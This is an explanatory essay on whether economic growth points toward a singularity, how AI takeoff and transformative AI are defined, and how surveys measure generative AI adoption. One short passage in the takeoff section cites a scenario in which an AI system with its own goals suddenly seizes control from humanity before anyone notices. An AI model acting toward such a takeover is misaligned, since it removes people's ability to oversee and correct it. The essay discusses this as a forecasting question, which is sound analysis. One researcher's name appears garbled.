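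A single chart therefore can't establish that intelligence is heading for a singularity, even if a hyperbola fits every point. One would have to check whether other measures of the same system are also heading for infinity, or whether the chart only reflects an error rate falling to zero. A flattening benchmark curve can also mislead, because scores can't exceed 100% and so level off near the top even if the underlying ability is growing faster than ever.

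### Two readings of economic history

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke.

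Kremer (1993) gave an economic explanation for the curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Kremer assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, so twice as many people come up with twice as many inventions. Everyone can use an invention without using it up, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Kremer also assumes that, for most of history, better technology allowed more people to live at the same low income, so population's growth rate was proportional to technology's. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to population itself, which is the growth equation with r = 2.

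Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth per year. If that relationship continued from 1990, when 5.3 billion people were alive, population would reach infinity about 36 years later, again in 2026. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with each other, those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change.

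*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) studies the value of the world's annual output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Its model includes random shocks, so a plague or a war can affect growth long afterwards. The model puts the singularity at 2047, give or take 16 years. But world output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths the model simulated from earlier data, and the next two data points, 1870 and 1913, were also unusually high. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. One would expect errors like these if growth had jumped in the industrial revolution and then levelled off.

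Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, the explosion was followed by a collapse. He also notes that innovations take time to spread, which rules out a real infinity for much the same reason that Ord's generation time does.

The other reading is that history consists of a few long eras of exponential growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits two such models to world output since two million BC. The first adds four exponentials. The second, which Hanson prefers, has three exponentials and lets an old and a new economy either compete or support each other.

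| Era | Doubling time with four exponentials | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming, dominant from about 4800 BC | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, dominant from 1730 | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years, dominant from 1903 | 6.3 years, dominant from 2020 |

The sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison somewhat favors the exponentials, because a model with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit the data more closely.

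In the preferred model, each era's doubling time is roughly 150 to 250 times shorter than the one before. If another era followed this pattern, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Three ratios are weak evidence for that forecast, and one of them compares the hunting era with the growth of animal brains. A model that sums four exponentials gives a doubling time for the next era of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The preferred model also has the economy shifting to a 6.3-year doubling time around 2020, but by Roodman's figures world output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019.

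Both readings allow for an economic explosion, but with different amounts of warning. If growth is hyperbolic, its rate climbs gradually, so economists could watch it rise for decades. In Hanson's account, a new sector can grow extremely fast while still too small to affect world output. In his illustration, a new era barely affects world growth in 2040 but noticeably affects it in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If Hanson is right, it makes sense to track the fastest-growing parts of the economy as well as world output.

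### How reliable are the early data?

The two readings draw on many of the same population estimates. For early periods, economists mostly calculate world output by multiplying the population by a subsistence income. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC, for example, is 4 million people times $400. Many of the population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that most of the figures for years before 1500 in McEvedy and Jones's atlas are little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but they gave populations as far back as 400 BC. They also defended their world total for AD 1 by saying that it fitted the rising curve they expected. A curve fitted to these figures therefore partly reflects what McEvedy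 and Jones already believed.

Figures that depend on an assumed growth curve are poor evidence for any curve, though the assumption doesn't necessarily favour a hyperbola. Kremer argued that if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps in their figures by assuming exponential growth, this would have made his own theory look worse.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a long hyperbolic trend had "very little empirical support" and that a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

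Hanson's eras have the same weakness. He assumed about 10,000 people in two million BC, and the usual estimate for 10,000 BC is 4 million. Those two numbers alone imply a doubling time of about 230,000 years, the same as his first model gives for the hunting era. So the figure is little more than an average over two million years, and it can't show that growth was steady in between.

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 were mostly unreliable, but argued that removing them also removes evidence against continuous acceleration. In the period since 1500, for which the data are better, growth sped up in a way that three exponentials fit badly. Roodman, also replying to Garfinkel, objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether r is 2, although any r above 1 leads to a singularity. Roodman's estimate of r for world output is about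 1.55. He was still open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and thought the episodes might all be in the past.

Christiano and Roodman are right that Garfinkel's criticism doesn't refute the hyperbola, but it removes much of the reason to trust the date the hyperbola gives for a singularity. The long-run data show that growth was far faster after 1800 than in ancient times, but they are too poor to show whether it had been accelerating all along.

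### Why did the acceleration stop?

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) confirms that growth was hyperbolic earlier but projects that population will peak around 2030. That seems too soon, since the growth rate took about fifty years to halve and would have to fall to zero in another ten.

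Kremer's explanation for the slowdown is that once technology improves faster than population can grow, people become richer, and above a certain income they have fewer children. More output then no longer leads to more people and more inventors. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change, together with standard growth theory, explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of output per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years. If ideas get harder to find, even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population, as *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains.

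Recent productivity growth may not even be exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, as in the growth equation with r = 0. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labour or capital doesn't explain.

AI could restart the older feedback loop if it did the work of inventors. A richer economy could then produce more researchers by building more computers, even if people kept having fewer children. Whether growth would become hyperbolic again would depend on how quickly ideas got harder to find and how soon each generation of AI could help build the next.

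## What is a takeoff, and when is AI called transformative?

Many forecasters are less concerned with whether growth becomes infinite than with the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. AI Impacts finds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous. The best-known definitions place its start and end at different points, and one of them uses no measure of AI at all, so two people can both predict a "slow takeoff" and expect very different things.

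### Bostrom, Christiano and Davidson

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a takeoff as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. People could adapt during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they would have to rely on preparations they had already made.

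Bostrom's starting point for a takeoff is hard to apply to AI that improves unevenly. By the time a system matched people at its weakest skill, it might already be far beyond them at most others. In that case, its takeoff would be nearly over by the point where Bostrom's definition says it begins.

In 2018 Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by world economic output instead. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. This definition can be applied without judging how intelligent a machine is.

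Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" also requires enough computers to replace everyone who does the task.

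World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that the mark is fairly arbitrary. With a 5% mark, a single success such as self-driving vehicles might count as the start of takeoff, while by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about how AI gets from being hugely useful to matching humans. He expects superintelligence less than a year after AI matches humans.

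### Davidson's estimate and its revisions

Davidson calculates the length of a takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do every cognitive task than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, or four factors of ten, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. If AI gave researchers no help, effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about half a factor of ten each year, so the takeoff would take

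4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

A fuller simulation, in which AI takes over some of the research, gives about five years. When Davidson ran it many times with different inputs, the median was about three years. His best guess, after allowing for what the model leaves out, was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

Effective compute has since grown much faster than Davidson assumed. He expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, but John CroxTherefore found 10.7 times when he checked in 2025 with data from Epoch AI, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Most of the error came from software efficiency, which tripled each year instead of rising by 30%. With the newer figures, Davidson's model puts the arrival of AI that can do all cognitive tasks in 2030, whereas his original median was 2043. AI Futures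 Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a similar result, with medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

These revisions change the date but not the definition, and they probably shorten the takeoff too. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, effective compute increases by a factor of 10,000 in just under four years, even if AI gives researchers no further help. That is half as long as in Davidson's first calculation.

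In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) define the threshold for explosive growth by the strength of feedback loops instead of a percentage of tasks automated. Better technology in one area of research speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, AI automates all software research but only 5% in other sectors, and a mathematical singularity follows within six years. By Davidson's 2023 measure, the takeoff might not have started at the beginning of those six years, because AI could still do far less than 20% of the economy's cognitive work.

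### How fast is a slow takeoff?

To double in T years, an economy has to grow by 2^(1/T) − 1 each year.

| Doubling time | Yearly growth | Where it comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | Christiano's one-year doubling |
| 4 years | 19% | Christiano's four-year doubling |
| 15 years | 4.7% | The shortest doubling so far, from 1962 to 1977 |
| 23 years | 3% | Roughly the current rate |

The 15-year record comes from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, which calculates doubling times from Roodman's data. In a "slow" takeoff, world output would double in four years, far faster than any doubling on record. It would have to grow at more than six times its current rate throughout that period. The takeoff is called slow only in contrast to one in which output doubles in one year without first having doubled in four.

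The report also compares successive doublings. If one doubling takes 24 years and the next takes 8, the ratio is 3. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Between 1100 and 1913 every ratio was between 2 and 3, and since then every ratio has been below 2. The most recent doubling took 19 years, so if the next took 4 years, the ratio would be almost 5. That takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test but fast by Davidson's ratio.

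Growth can also be very uneven within the four years. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI can replace people in any job, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year, human output grows by 3%, and AI starts at a little over 1% of the total. World output then grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in four successive years, and by just over 100% in the fifth. Output more than doubles in the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow, but nearly two-thirds of that increase comes in the fourth year.

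In this model, the takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year. If it grew fivefold a year, for example, the economy would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling. AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion in December 2025, growing about 4.1-fold a year. If AI output grew at that rate until it rivalled human output, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. But revenue is an imperfect guide to output, and AI Futures Project notes that every earlier technology sector that grew this quickly eventually levelled off.

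### Speed and continuity

A takeoff can be fast without any jump. In the example where AI output grows fivefold each year, output never departs from its trend, yet the economy changes almost beyond recognition within a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson's model assumes that AI improves continuously as researchers put in more effort, and it still produces some takeoffs that last less than a year.

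A jump doesn't have to start a takeoff either. The first transatlantic telegraph cable made messages much faster, but world output didn't jump. So someone who says that AI progress will be "gradual" could mean that it will take a long time or only that it will have no sudden jumps, and these call for different preparations.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff largely because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one, and so comes first. If AI slightly weaker than the most powerful systems has almost as large an effect, the economy will be growing extremely fast before those systems exist. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern.

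The argument depends on weaker AI being useful. Chimpanzees are closely related to people but do no science, so AI just below some level might also achieve very little. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will try to make weak systems as useful as they can. Hundreds of millions of people have found a use for chatbots that fall well short of superintelligence, which supports his reply but doesn't show that such systems can make the world economy grow by 19% a year. Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

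Davidson points out that if the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because weaker systems then do more to speed up the research.

### When has a takeoff started?

Altman wrote in 2025 that "the takeoff has started", but he didn't say what marks the start of one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on a single condition either.

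| Start condition | End point | What would show that it had started |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human level | Superintelligence | An agreed test of human-level intelligence |
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | Estimates for each task, weighted by 2020 earnings |
| AI can replace all of an AI company's programmers | Superintelligence, or AI that at least matches top experts | The company's own records |
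| AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output | Growth about ten times as fast | An estimate of what output would be without AI |
| World output grows by 5% a year, mainly through new technology | Growth of 20% a year | National accounts |

The condition about programmers comes from AI Futures Project, which calls such a system an automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as a system that an AI company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep using for software engineering. The engineers could still be useful at that point, but AI alone would be worth more to the company than engineers alone.

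Even takeoffs measured from this starting point can have different endpoints. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three. AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how countries might verify limits on AI, uses a lower bar. Its takeoff starts at the same point but ends when AI surpasses human scientific abilities in every field. The model's full-speed scenario assumes this takes 18 months, so the figure doesn't confirm anyone's forecast.

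Altman's statement was false by the economic criteria. World output was growing at about 3% a year, and the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was about 1/250 of $5 trillion. Revenue excludes the value users get beyond what they pay, but that extra value could hardly close the gap. The automated coder hadn't arrived either. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, also of AI Futures Project, put his median date for it in mid-2028.

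It is harder to say whether AI had reached Davidson's 20% mark, because the mark is about what AI could do if organisations adapted to it. In 2023 he put AI below 1%, based on estimates of the AI market's size. But that method counts only AI work that customers already pay for, so it would give too low a figure if companies were slow to adopt AI. Davidson accepts that the percentage is hard to measure directly.

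The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. Impact could lag behind capabilities, or it could take off faster if organisations adopted each generation of AI more quickly than the last. The timing might also differ between fields, because a law or an equipment shortage that delays AI in medicine may not delay it in warfare.

### Transformative AI

Some definitions specify the effects AI must have without specifying how intelligent it must be. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under this definition, a collection of narrow systems could qualify if together they transformed science and industry, but a superintelligence that was never used outside the laboratory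 would not.

The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests quantifying this as a roughly tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. Starting from 3% a year, that means about 30%, with output doubling about every two and a half years. This is a reasonable reading of the historical comparison. World output was doubling about every 223 years in the period up to 1820, and the most recent doubling took 19, so growth has become about 12 times as fast. But that speedup took two centuries, and Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify how quickly AI would have to produce a similar one.

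*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) proposes three levels of societal change from AI, each practically irreversible. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain, such as warfare or education. Nuclear weapons are a historical example of such narrow change, since they changed how great powers fight and threaten each other but not how most people work. Transformative AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would change them as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

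Karnofsky's transformative AI is therefore what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call radically transformative. Someone who says that AI will be "transformative" may be predicting a change on the scale of electricity or of the industrial revolution. World output never doubled in less than 15 years while electricity spread, so AI could match electricity's impact without bringing growth near Christiano's four-year doubling.

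### Could people recognise the threshold in time?

The industrial revolution would have failed most of these economic tests while it was happening. Between 1820 and 1870, world output grew by less than 1% a year on Roodman's figures, so a test requiring 5% growth would have missed it. That test can also give false alarms. Davidson treats 5% as a sign that something extraordinary is happening, but growth was last above that level in 1974 when averaged over five years, and in 2006 for a single year. He therefore adds that new technology must be the main cause and excludes recoveries from wars or disasters.

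Growth statistics might also lag far behind AI. In Davidson's model, an unlimited supply of AI workers would raise output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stayed the same, because tasks such as building a house can't be done by thinking alone. He warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous capabilities. In the most extreme case he describes, regulation keeps AI out of the economy, so growth looks normal until a system with goals of its own suddenly takes control from humanity.

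A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would give some warning. In the example where AI output triples every year, economists would see growth of 11% in the second year, which would be hard to dismiss. But they could not confirm that the takeoff was slow until the full four years had passed. By then AI would produce half the world's output, and the first one-year doubling would be about to begin. In Bostrom's fast takeoff there might be no warning. He writes that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost".

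Another reason the levels that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe are difficult to confirm early is that nobody can observe that a change is irreversible while it is under way, although people can observe dependence on AI. If a hospital or a tax office could no longer do its work without AI, going back would already be expensive, even if national output had hardly changed.

Tests of what AI can do should give earlier warning than economic data, if the tests keep working. Kokotajlo worries that METR will have largely given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. Researchers might then be unable to tell whether the time horizon was still growing exponentially or heading for infinity. He would prefer to track how much AI speeds up programmers, with a careful study every six months. Researchers could then estimate when AI would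 make every engineer ten times as productive. He thinks AI would also start to get much better at choosing research directions at about that time.

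## How is adoption of generative AI measured?

Large national surveys in August 2026 estimated the share of American workers who used AI at 16%, 32%, 40.5% and 53%. The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things as use.

Researchers can measure adoption by counting the people, workers or firms that use generative AI, or the tasks or hours in which it is used. A count of people does not distinguish light users from heavy ones, and a count of firms does not distinguish a firm where one employee uses AI from one where all of them do.

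Measured adoption also depends on the recall period and the minimum frequency of use. Someone who last used a chatbot months ago counts as a user if the question covers the past year, but not if it covers the past two weeks. An industry association's figure of 75% counts everyone who has ever used generative AI, including people who tried ChatGPT once in 2022 and never went back. Such a figure can hardly fall, even if many people stop using the technology.

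The wording of a survey can also change its results. Some surveys ask about "artificial intelligence" and others about "generative AI", and people don't always know when they are using either. Someone who accepts a sentence suggested by a word processor has probably used generative AI, but may well say they haven't.

Survey researchers choose how to weight the answers. In a survey of people, weights make the sample resemble the population. In a survey of firms, they also determine whether a small firm counts as much as a large one. Researchers can also study AI companies' records of what users typed, instead of using a survey.

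### The Real-Time Population Survey

The GenAI Adoption Tracker takes its figures from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The survey has run since 2020 and has covered generative AI every three months since August 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) explains how the survey works.

The survey company Qualtrics has a panel of about 15 million people who signed up online. It invites members so that the sample resembles the population in age, sex, education, income and several other traits. About 5,000 people answer each survey and receive roughly $2 each. Qualtrics drops anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers.

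The questions on AI begin with a short definition of generative AI that gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. People with jobs then answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and everyone answers a similar question about use outside work. The figure for use for any purpose includes everyone who answers yes to either question. Neither question gives a period or a minimum frequency, so respondents decide whether occasional use counts. The researchers modelled the wording on questions that the government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003.

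Because the panel is not a random sample, Bick and colleagues give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, so that the sample matches the government's Current Population Survey on 48 statistics, including education, employment and broad occupation. Weighting can't correct for traits that the government doesn't record. For example, people who answer online surveys for money may be more interested in new technology. Some evidence suggests that this problem is small. Bick and colleagues' estimate of ChatGPT use was close to one from a survey that chose home addresses at random and included people without internet access, although that comparison used data from 2024, when fewer people used AI.

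Bick and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since people may not notice the AI inside other software.

In August 2026, according to Harvard University's tracker, 60.8% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it for work. Workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using it and saved 2.1% of all working hours by doing so. These percentages cover all workers, including those who never use AI. If users work as many hours as everyone else, they spent about 13% of their working time with AI (5.3 / 0.405) and saved about 5%. In a 40-hour week, that is about five hours of use and two hours saved.

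### Did use at work fall in the summer of 2026?

Three months earlier, in May, the same survey had found that 45.2% of employed people used generative AI for work, for 6.3% of all working hours. By August, the share of workers had fallen by 4.7 percentage points and the share of hours by one point. About two-thirds of the drop in hours came from having fewer users, and the rest from less use per user. The share of people who used AI for any purpose barely changed, from about 62% to 60.8%.

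The tracker shows these figures without confidence intervals, but it is possible to estimate one. The four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026 had 14,655 employed respondents, or about 3,660 each. If the August 2026 survey was about the same size and both were simple random samples, the 95% margin of error for the change would be

1.96 × √((0.452 × 0.548 + 0.405 × 0.595) / 3,660) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The fall was twice as large. Weighting makes a survey less precise than this formula assumes, but it would have to more than double the margin for the fall to lie within it. Random sampling error is therefore an unlikely explanation by itself. The formula doesn't cover changes in who joins the panel or accepts an invitation, though, and those could also move the result.

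The fall might be seasonal, because many people are on holiday in August and most schools are still closed or have only just reopened. But there was no sign of a summer dip in 2025. Use outside work rose from 45.9% in the second quarter to 48.6% in the third, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. Use at work rose from 49.6% to 61.5% among managers, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and from 52.4% to 62.4% in professional services. One summer is weak evidence, though, and fast growth that year could have hidden a seasonal dip.

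A plateau would fit this survey's longer record. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers already used generative AI in November 2025. The share was almost the same nine months later. But the polling company Gallup found continued growth over that period. In its surveys, the share of employees who use AI at least a few times a year rose from 46% in the last quarter of 2025 to 50% in February, as Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and then to 53% in August. Daily use rose from 13% to 16% between February and August.

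The May reading may have been unusually high. Between February and May, use outside work rose by 3.5 points, its largest quarterly gain in a year, and managers' use at work rose by seven. A high reading in May followed by a slightly low one in August would produce a sharp fall even if actual use had changed little. This seems more likely than a sudden drop in use, but it doesn't rule out a plateau. A second low reading in November, after the summer holidays, would make a plateau much more likely.

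### Why other surveys give different figures

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* covers employees aged 18 and over, drawn from a panel that it recruits by random sampling. The European Central Bank asks about AI in its Consumer Expectations Survey, which reaches about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The US Census Bureau surveys firms.

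| Survey | Unit | What counts as use | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Using generative AI for the job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | AI a few times a year or more | 53% | August 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | AI a few times a week or more | 32% | August 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | AI daily | 16% | August 2026 |
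| ECB | Euro area workers | Any use of AI at work | 52% | 2026 |
| ECB | Euro area workers | AI at least weekly | 44% | August 2026 |
| ECB | Euro area workers | AI daily | About 18% | August 2026 |
| Census Bureau | US firms | AI in a business function in the past two weeks | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

The gap between Gallup's 53% and the Real-Time Population Survey's 40.5% probably comes mostly from occasional users. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) explains that Gallup's respondents choose from a list that runs from "daily" through "a few times a year" to "never". Someone who has used AI four times since January can choose "a few times a year" on that list, but might reasonably answer no when asked for a yes or no on whether they use generative AI for their job. The 40.5% figure lies between Gallup's 32% and 53%, as one would expect if some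 occasional users say yes and others say no. Gallup also asks about AI in general and includes workers over 64, but it is hard to say how much either matters.

Timing explains smaller gaps between survey results. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a two-year study by Gallup and two partner organisations, which found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly. That is four points below Gallup's August figure but the same as its February figure.

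European workers seem far ahead of Americans in weekly use of AI, at 44% against 32%, but only slightly ahead in daily use. The surveys' answer options may partly explain why the weekly gap is larger. The ECB's figure includes people who use AI once a week. Gallup's options go from "a few times a week" straight to "a few times a month", so someone who uses AI once a week has no exact match and may choose the lower option. Daily use is less affected by this problem, so it is the better figure for comparing the two regions.

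The ECB's figures of 52% and 44% differ because the higher one includes less frequent users, as Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) points out. For the higher figure, the ECB asks workers whether they "personally use artificial intelligence" in their work, giving ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. The share who said yes was 26% in 2024 and 41% in 2025.

Estimates of time saved also depend on whom they cover. The median AI user in the ECB's survey reported saving three hours a week, about 7.7% of median working time. The American tracker reports savings of 2.1%, but that figure covers all workers, including those who don't use AI. American users saved about 5% of their time by the calculation above, so the gap between European and American users is much smaller. Not all users save time. Only 48.8% of euro area workers both used AI and saved time with it, according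 to Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*.

The Census Bureau's figure is low partly because most firms are small and every firm counts equally. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share from 18% to 32%, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*. The 32% is the share of workers employed by firms that use AI, not the share who use it themselves. Some of those workers may not use AI at all, while other workers use ChatGPT at firms whose managers don't know about it.

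Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that about a quarter of firms used AI by December 2026, on the Census Bureau's measure. The bureau changed its method in late 2025, so growth over a longer period is difficult to measure. Allen reports growth of 68% in the year to September 2025, before the change.

Surveys of firms can disagree even more than surveys of workers. In the euro area, almost 90% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, as do 60% of those with fewer than ten, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026). By this measure, even the smallest European firms would be more than twice as likely to use AI as the average American firm. A gap this large is probably due more to what each survey counts as use than to how firms behave.

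### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues asked workers about individual tasks in four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, because a national adoption rate can't show whether workers in a few occupations use AI for everything or workers in many occupations use it a little. Each respondent named an occupation and saw the ten tasks rated most important for it in a government database. Respondents selected the tasks they do, 4.7 on average, and then those that generative AI regularly helps them with.

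The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but at least half do so in only about 40% of occupations. Adoption is lower for tasks, with more than 40% of tasks above 20% adoption, fewer than 3% above 50%, and none above 70%.

| Occupation | Share using generative AI at work |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% |
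| Chief executives | 79.7% |
| Software developers | 78.8% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |

Among tasks, reading documents to gather technical information has the highest rate of AI use, at 61.3%. No respondent used AI to drive a truck or collect biological specimens from patients. Some of these extremes may be due to small samples, because the lists include any occupation or task with at least 20 observations. If none of 20 people uses AI for a task, the true rate could still be above 10%.

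Adoption rates are lower for tasks than for occupations partly because of how adoption is counted. A programmer who uses AI only to write code counts as an adopter in the occupation figures, but as a non-adopter for every other task in the job. If the database split each task into two, the task rates would probably fall further without anyone changing how they work. It is therefore safer to apply "shallow" to adoption by occupation, since most occupations still have a majority of non-users.

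Access to capable AI doesn't explain who uses it. Several research groups have scored occupations by how much AI could help with the work. Of the six scores that Bick and colleagues tested, the best accounted for 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations. Another implied that 54% of receptionists would use generative AI, about seven times the actual share. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules about confidential data, fixed procedures and weaker computer skills limit adoption among clerical workers in particular.

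People who do the same task also differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it. The task explains only about 11% of this variation. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, while age, sex, race and education add almost nothing. Some people use AI for much of their work, while colleagues in the same job don't use it at all.

Experience may be one reason. Among people who used AI for at least one task, those who had started at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because enthusiasts might both start earlier and use AI more. The researchers also found that workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones for which AI is popular among people in general. By this method, a rise of 10 percentage points in the use of AI for other tasks goes with a rise of 5 to 7 points for that task.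 This fits the idea that people learn to use AI where it is obviously helpful and then try it elsewhere, though the method assumes that enthusiasts don't end up with different tasks from their colleagues.

If that is right, use should deepen as people gain experience. But between November 2024 and May 2026, the average time that users spent with generative AI at work was flat, even as more people took it up. New users who used it lightly could have hidden growth among experienced ones, but the average can't show whether this happened.

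### Surveys and chat logs

AI companies can observe use directly, without relying on users' memory. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot by the work activities involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have published similar data on ChatGPT and Claude.

These logs contain no information about people who don't use the chatbot, so they can't give an adoption rate on their own. They show each task's share of conversations, which according to Bick and colleagues depends on three things:

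chats about a task = workers who do it × share of them who use AI for it × chats per user

Suppose that in a workforce of 1,000, 400 people write reports and 100 write code. If 30% of the report writers use AI for two chats a week each, those 120 users produce 240 chats a week. If 60% of the coders use it for ten chats a week each, those 60 users produce 600. Coding has two and a half times as many chats as report writing but half as many users.

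The companies also count chats differently. OpenAI counts every message separately, while Anthropic and Microsoft count whole conversations, so long conversations carry more weight in OpenAI's figures. The OpenAI and Anthropic data that the researchers used also left out employers' accounts, although both companies have since released data on business use.

Bick and colleagues think the main problem is that the software sorting the chats usually doesn't know the user's occupation. For example, when an economics professor asks for help analysing data, the matching task in the government database is researching a topic in the professor's field. The software is likely to choose a general data analysis category that the database doesn't list for economics professors.

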